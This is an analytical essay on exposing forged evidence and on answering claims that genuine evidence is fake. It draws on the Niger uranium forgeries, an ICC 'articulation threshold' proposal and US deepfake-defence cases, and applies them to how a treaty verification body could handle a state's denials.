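The IAEA asked Washington for details on 6 January. Washington sent the papers on 4 February, and the agency reported on 3 March that they were forgeries. Four days later ElBaradei told the Security Council that they were "not authentic".

His statement, which the agency published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, describes the checks. The agency first asked both governments, and both denied the deal. Iraq also said that one of its officials had toured several African countries in February 1999, and it thought this trip might have started the reports. The agency then obtained genuine letters from several parts of Niger's government and compared their form, format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect papers. Outside experts agreed with its conclusion.

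The forged documents about Iraq buying uranium from Niger had the wrong letterheads and gave officials the wrong titles, and the agreement cited an outdated law. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA missed some of these clues because it was waiting for a translation, which did not reproduce the errors of format and grammar. In a memo of 11 March 2003, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger*, CIA analysts accepted the International Atomic Energy Agency's finding that the documents were not authentic.

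Comparing the documents with genuine letters from Niger did more to expose the forgery than Iraq's denial did. A forger today could ask a chatbot to check weekdays, titles and legal citations, but would still need genuine letters to copy.

France had seemed to confirm the story. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it. The IAEA's chief inspector for Iraq later told the Americans that the French had relied on the same papers, so their report was not independent confirmation.

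Exposing the forgery did not prove Iraq innocent. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) points out that Iraq might still have tried to import uranium in some other way. The war still began on 20 March, less than two weeks after ElBaradei spoke.

### The articulation threshold

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, by Seyed Mohammad Sadegh Dashti of the University of Tehran, offers the most detailed proposal for separating true objections from empty ones. The proposal concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC) and has three stages.

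In the first, the party offering a digital item explains what it is, where it came from, who collected it and how they have kept it since. The explanation has to be fuller the more the case depends on the item, so a background picture needs less than a recording of a commander ordering a crime. The party also hands over any credentials, watermarks or labels the file carries, and discloses any AI enhancement it knows of. It doesn't have to run every exhibit through a detector.

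The second stage is the articulation threshold, a rule that whoever calls an item fake must give a specific reason before extra scrutiny begins. They do not have to prove that the item is fake. Inconsistent dates in the file, an unexplained edit, a gap in the chain of custody, two conflicting versions, or evidence that the same source has spread fakes before would be enough. Saying that videos can be faked would not be enough, and neither would the absence of credentials or a screenshot of a detector's score with nothing to support it.

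If the objector meets the threshold, the judges examine the item more closely the more important it is and the more serious the doubt. They might ask only for the best copy and the collector's notes, or they might hear experts or look for corroboration. They could also give the item less weight or, in exceptional cases, exclude it.

Dashti argues that the threshold is compatible with the ICC's founding treaty, which forbids the court to shift the burden of proof to the accused or make him rebut anything. The threshold only decides how much checking an item gets. An item that escapes extra review can still turn out to be weak, and the prosecutor must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same threshold applies to a prosecutor who calls defence evidence fake. Dashti compares it with the ICC's rule that a defendant must announce an alibi in advance, though he accepts that an alibi is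 a different kind of claim. His argument would fail if the accused had to hire an expert before the judges would consider his challenge.

Dashti would therefore lower the threshold when the other side holds the material the objector needs. In January 2003 even the IAEA had not seen the Niger papers, so nobody could reasonably have expected Iraq to find the faults in them. Once Iraq had copies, it could have met the threshold by checking the dates in them against a calendar.

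No ICC chamber has yet ruled on a full objection of this kind, so the scheme is untested. Dashti also acknowledges that the scheme cannot deal with an authentic recording of a staged event.

### The deepfake defence in national courts

American judges have already heard lawyers suggest that genuine recordings are fake, a tactic known as the deepfake defence. In the best-known example, Walter Huang's family sued Tesla over his death in a 2018 crash in California, which happened while his car's Autopilot system was on. The family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded remarks, including his 2016 claim that Tesla's cars could already drive more safely than a person. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were genuine, and argued that Musk, like many famous people, was a frequent subject of deepfakes.

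In April 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker found the argument that recordings of Musk might be deepfakes deeply troubling, because it would let any celebrity disown what he had said in public. In a tentative ruling, she ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours. Musk knew whether he had said the words, so she could have him questioned instead of relying on a deepfake detector.

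Lawyers for Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, who were tried over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, also suggested that AI might have made or altered videos used against them. Both men were convicted. Many cameras had recorded the attack, and Reffitt's son testified against him.

Pfefferkorn reported in 2025 that the deepfake defence had failed in American courts. She adds that attempts to pass off deepfakes as evidence seem to be rare and easy to expose, possibly because of lawyers' ethical rules. Those rules don't bind ambassadors, so that restraint is missing between states. The court record may also understate how often the defence works, because there is no judgment when a prosecutor drops a video to avoid an expensive argument.

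Courts also see the opposite problem, forged evidence presented as genuine. In the California case *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a deepfake video as witness testimony. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness's face barely moved and that her mannerisms repeated. *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*, by CivAI and the National Center for State Courts, shows a much better version that CivAI staff made with an ordinary consumer tool. It warns that forensically examining every disputed item could severely slow the courts and put poorer parties at a disadvantage.

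*Deepfakes in Court*, an article on national security cases, recommends that judges hold a hearing on suspected fakes well before trial. American courts normally admit an item if it is more likely than not to be what the party offering it claims. The article would have judges also weigh the harm that would follow if the item turned out to be fake. Its authors distrust detectors, partly because in their own tests four detectors missed between 71% and 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagged up to 15% of the real videos. Those tests are now old, and both detectors and fakes have changed since.

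#### The proposed American rules

The committee that drafts U.S. federal evidence rules has written draft Rule 901(c), which is close to the articulation threshold. A party who says that AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Dashti would require less of the objector, accepting a good reason without evidence that the item is fake. According to Pfefferkorn, the committee decided in May 2025 to keep its draft in reserve, because few deepfakes had reached the courts and existing methods seemed to work.

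The committee's other proposal, Rule 707, would apply the standard for expert witnesses to AI output that a party openly offers in place of an expert's opinion. In May 2025 the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Public comment ended in February 2026. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant.

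The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules discussed Rule 707 again on 7 May 2026 (Judge Jesse Furman, committee chair, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). It considered two additions on AI evidence that day and advanced neither (Mondaq, *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*). According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. The committee planned a small conference on it for the autumn of 2026. For now, American judges handle claims of AI forgery under rules that predate the technology.

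### What carries over to a verification body

An ICC defendant often lacks the original file, whereas State B has most of what it would need to expose a forged memo. It knows which letterhead its ministry used, whether the reference number exists and whether the official who supposedly signed was abroad that day. Dashti's reason for lowering the threshold therefore applies only to what the accuser withholds, such as the date it received the memo and the file's metadata. For everything else, the body could fairly expect more from State B than from an ICC defendant.

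Whether State B gives a reason is also evidence. When the forgery rate was 10%, 180 states had a leaked memo against them, of which 100 were guilty and 80 innocent. Suppose 60% of the innocent states can find a genuine fault in the forged memo, and 20% of the guilty ones invent a fault in the real one.

| What the accused state does | Guilty states | Innocent states | Chance that the state is guilty |
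|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no specific reason | 80 | 32 | 71% |
| Gives a reason | 20 | 48 | 29% |
| Gives a reason that fails when checked | 18 | 2.4 | 88% |
| Gives a reason that survives the check | 2 | 45.6 | 4% |

The last two rows assume that a check exposes 90% of the invented reasons and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. Before State B replied, the neutral government was 56% sure that State B was guilty. An empty denial raises that to 71%, and a specific reason can raise or lower it a lot once somebody has checked it. A threshold therefore saves time and also pushes State B to make a claim that others can test, as the Russian ministry did when it gave a date for the withdrawal from Bucha.

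Better forgeries weaken this reasoning. If only 20% of innocent states could find a fault in the forgery, they would fail to name one as often as guilty states do, and a denial without specifics would leave the estimate at 56%. Dashti's scheme allows for this, since an item that nobody has specifically challenged still gets only the weight it deserves. The council should follow the same rule and not treat the lack of a specific challenge as an admission of guilt.

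Other features of a court are harder to reproduce. Pennypacker could order Musk to testify, but no judge could order State B's minister to do so. Somebody also has to decide whether State B's reason is specific enough. If the council decides, governments will vote on that question as they would on the accusation itself, and State B's allies will accept any reason it gives.

The accuser should still have the burden of proof, meaning State B wins if the evidence leaves the question open. How much proof the accuser needs can depend on what the council wants to do. Dashti would require less proof for an ICC arrest warrant than at trial, and the council could likewise require less before an inspection than before sanctions. The OPCW's attribution team used a middle standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", in its finding on Douma.

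### Rules the agreement could contain

The verification body could state how confident it is that each item is authentic and, separately, that the violation occurred. It might report that the satellite image is almost certainly authentic, that the memo probably is, and that it has not reached a conclusion about the log. Governments then could not use doubts about the log as an excuse to ignore the image.

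But stated confidence can mislead. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed biological weapons. They relied largely on one informant, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service was questioning him and would not let the Americans question him directly. He had made up his account, and the CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004. Stating a confidence level openly can also help the accused state. If the body says it is 80% confident, State B's allies will emphasize the remaining 20% doubt.

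An independent technical panel could decide whether an objection meets the threshold and carry out the review. The parties would need to agree on its members before any accusation, when nobody knows whom the panel will judge. The panel would also need rules for its tools, as an experiment on images shows. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested five detection methods on 200 AI-made images and 200 genuine ones.

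| Methods that must flag an image | AI-made images caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 98% | 28% |
| At least two | 91.5% | 2% |
| At least three | 69% | 0% |

If a state may pick its own detector, the first row in effect applies, and a flag has a likelihood ratio of only 3.5. If two methods must agree, the ratio is about 46. The panel could therefore refuse to treat a single detector's flag as a specific reason. But all the fakes came from one image generator and the genuine pictures were old Flickr photographs, so the figures may not hold for satellite images and are no evidence about memos or logs.

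The panel's independence would also be in dispute. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, paid for Ali's research, and a government that distrusts Britain could object to the method for that reason alone. The accuser's intelligence service might also refuse to show foreign experts how it got the memo. The dispute inside the OPCW over Douma shows how useful a dissenting expert can be to the accused.

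A deadline would limit the delay. State B might have three days after receiving copies to give its reasons, and could add more later only if it learned something new. But honest objections can take time. The IAEA, with outside experts, needed 27 days to report on the Niger papers, and a small state without a forensic laboratory might need longer. Three days would be enough to check a calendar, a reference number or an official's travel, but not to analyse a long job log. A longer deadline for technical files would be fairer, as long as the vote on an inspection went ahead in the meantime.

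The body could also draw conclusions when a state withholds records. The International Court of Justice did something similar in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case. Two British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. The court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory, and it held Albania responsible. But when Britain refused to produce its own naval orders on grounds of secrecy, the court drew no conclusion against it from the refusal.

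A rule about withheld originals would need careful wording, because a forged memo has no original. If the body asked for one, an innocent State B could only say that it didn't exist, and a guilty State B would say the same. The body should instead ask for records that would exist whether or not the memo is genuine, such as the ministry's register of letters for that week or an ordinary job log from a declared site. If 80% of guilty states and 30% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal would raise the neutral government's estimate that State B is guilty from 56% to 77%. That is weaker evidence than refusing a limited inspection, and states have good reasons for keeping ministry registers secret. The accuser's refusals should count against it too, or it could hide a bad forgery by claiming to protect its source.

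The last option is to penalize false objections. Suppose the delay from a false objection is worth 10 units to State B and the panel can prove only a quarter of false objections false. The penalty must then exceed 40 units to deter State B. At that level, an honest state whose objections the panel wrongly judged false 5% of the time would face an expected penalty of about 2 units per objection, which few would find prohibitive.

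The panel will usually prove the objection false at about the time it proves the violation, so a further penalty for lying will hardly matter to State B if it already expects heavy sanctions. A fee for the review would not matter to a rich state either. A penalty is also dangerous if the panel is biased, because it would punish victims of forgery. The council could instead refuse to hear more objections from State B about the same item unless State B brought new evidence. This would barely burden an honest state and would limit how long a dishonest one could stall.

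### How a denial gives allies a reason to abstain

These rules help people who want to know whether the evidence is genuine, but some council members will already know that it is and will vote with State B anyway.

An ally that votes openly for a state it knows is cheating shows that it values the alliance more than the agreement. Its partners, its newspapers and perhaps its parliament will ask why. Abstaining until "the experts have settled the question of authenticity" is much easier to defend. Even if nobody believes State B's denial, it gives allies that reason to abstain.

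The denial helps the accused state most when abstentions count as votes against an inspection. Suppose seven members of a 15-member council vote for an inspection, three vote against and five abstain. The inspection goes ahead if it needs a majority of the votes cast, but fails by one vote if it needs a majority of the whole council, as it would under the MIRI researchers' draft treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for challenge inspections, three quarters of the council would have to vote to stop it, so the abstentions would help the accuser.

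The agreement could extend the articulation threshold to the voters, so that a member citing doubts about authenticity would have to name the item and the fault. That would make the excuse harder to use if the panel had found no fault, but the ally could instead say that it respected State B's sovereignty or wanted to give talks more time. Changing how abstentions count would probably do more, but it would also make it easier to send inspectors to an innocent state because of a forged memo.

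Accusers use doubtful evidence for political purposes too. The governments that invaded Iraq went ahead even after the IAEA showed that the Niger papers were forged. They had other arguments for the war, and nobody can know whether an earlier finding would have changed any minds.

### State B's denial in three stages

Suppose the agreement has a panel, a three-day deadline and a rule that a single detector's flag isn't enough. The accuser submits the satellite image, the leaked log and the memo.

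In the first stage, the accuser names the company that took the image and supplies the original file and an archived picture from a second company in another country. For the log and the memo, it gives the date it received each one, the hash it took that day and a list of everyone who has handled them. It tells only the panel how the employee got the memo. The panel accepts this as enough to begin, though it can't independently check the list.

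State B replies that AI made all three items. The panel reports that this is not a specific reason, so none of the items gets an extra review and the council can schedule its vote on an inspection. The panel adds that this does not mean it has found the items genuine.

On the third day State B tries again. It sends a detector's flag on the image, which the panel rejects under its rule. It says the ministry stopped using the memo's letterhead a year before the memo's date, and encloses a sample of the new one. It also says the log contains a column its software never writes. Both reasons are specific, so the memo and the log go to review.

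The panel checks the memo using the IAEA's method in the Niger case, asking foreign governments for letters they received from State B's ministry around that time. If several of these carry the old letterhead, State B's reason was false and its sample may be a forgery too. Using the figures in the table, the neutral government would then be 88% sure that State B was guilty. If all the letters carry the new letterhead, the memo is probably a fake, and the accuser will have to explain who gave it to them.

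To check the log, the panel asks State B for an ordinary log from one of its declared sites, with the trade secrets blacked out. If the disputed column appears there, State B's objection fails. If State B refuses, the panel can report the refusal to the council, but it can't test the objection and has to report the disputed log as undecided.

Suppose the old letterhead appears on letters in four embassies and State B refuses to show a log. The panel reports that the image is almost certainly authentic and that the memo probably is too. Seven members vote for an inspection and three vote against. The other five accept the panel's findings but abstain, saying that the two governments should talk first. Under the majority rule in the MIRI draft, the inspection does not go ahead, because seven votes are not a majority of the fifteen members.
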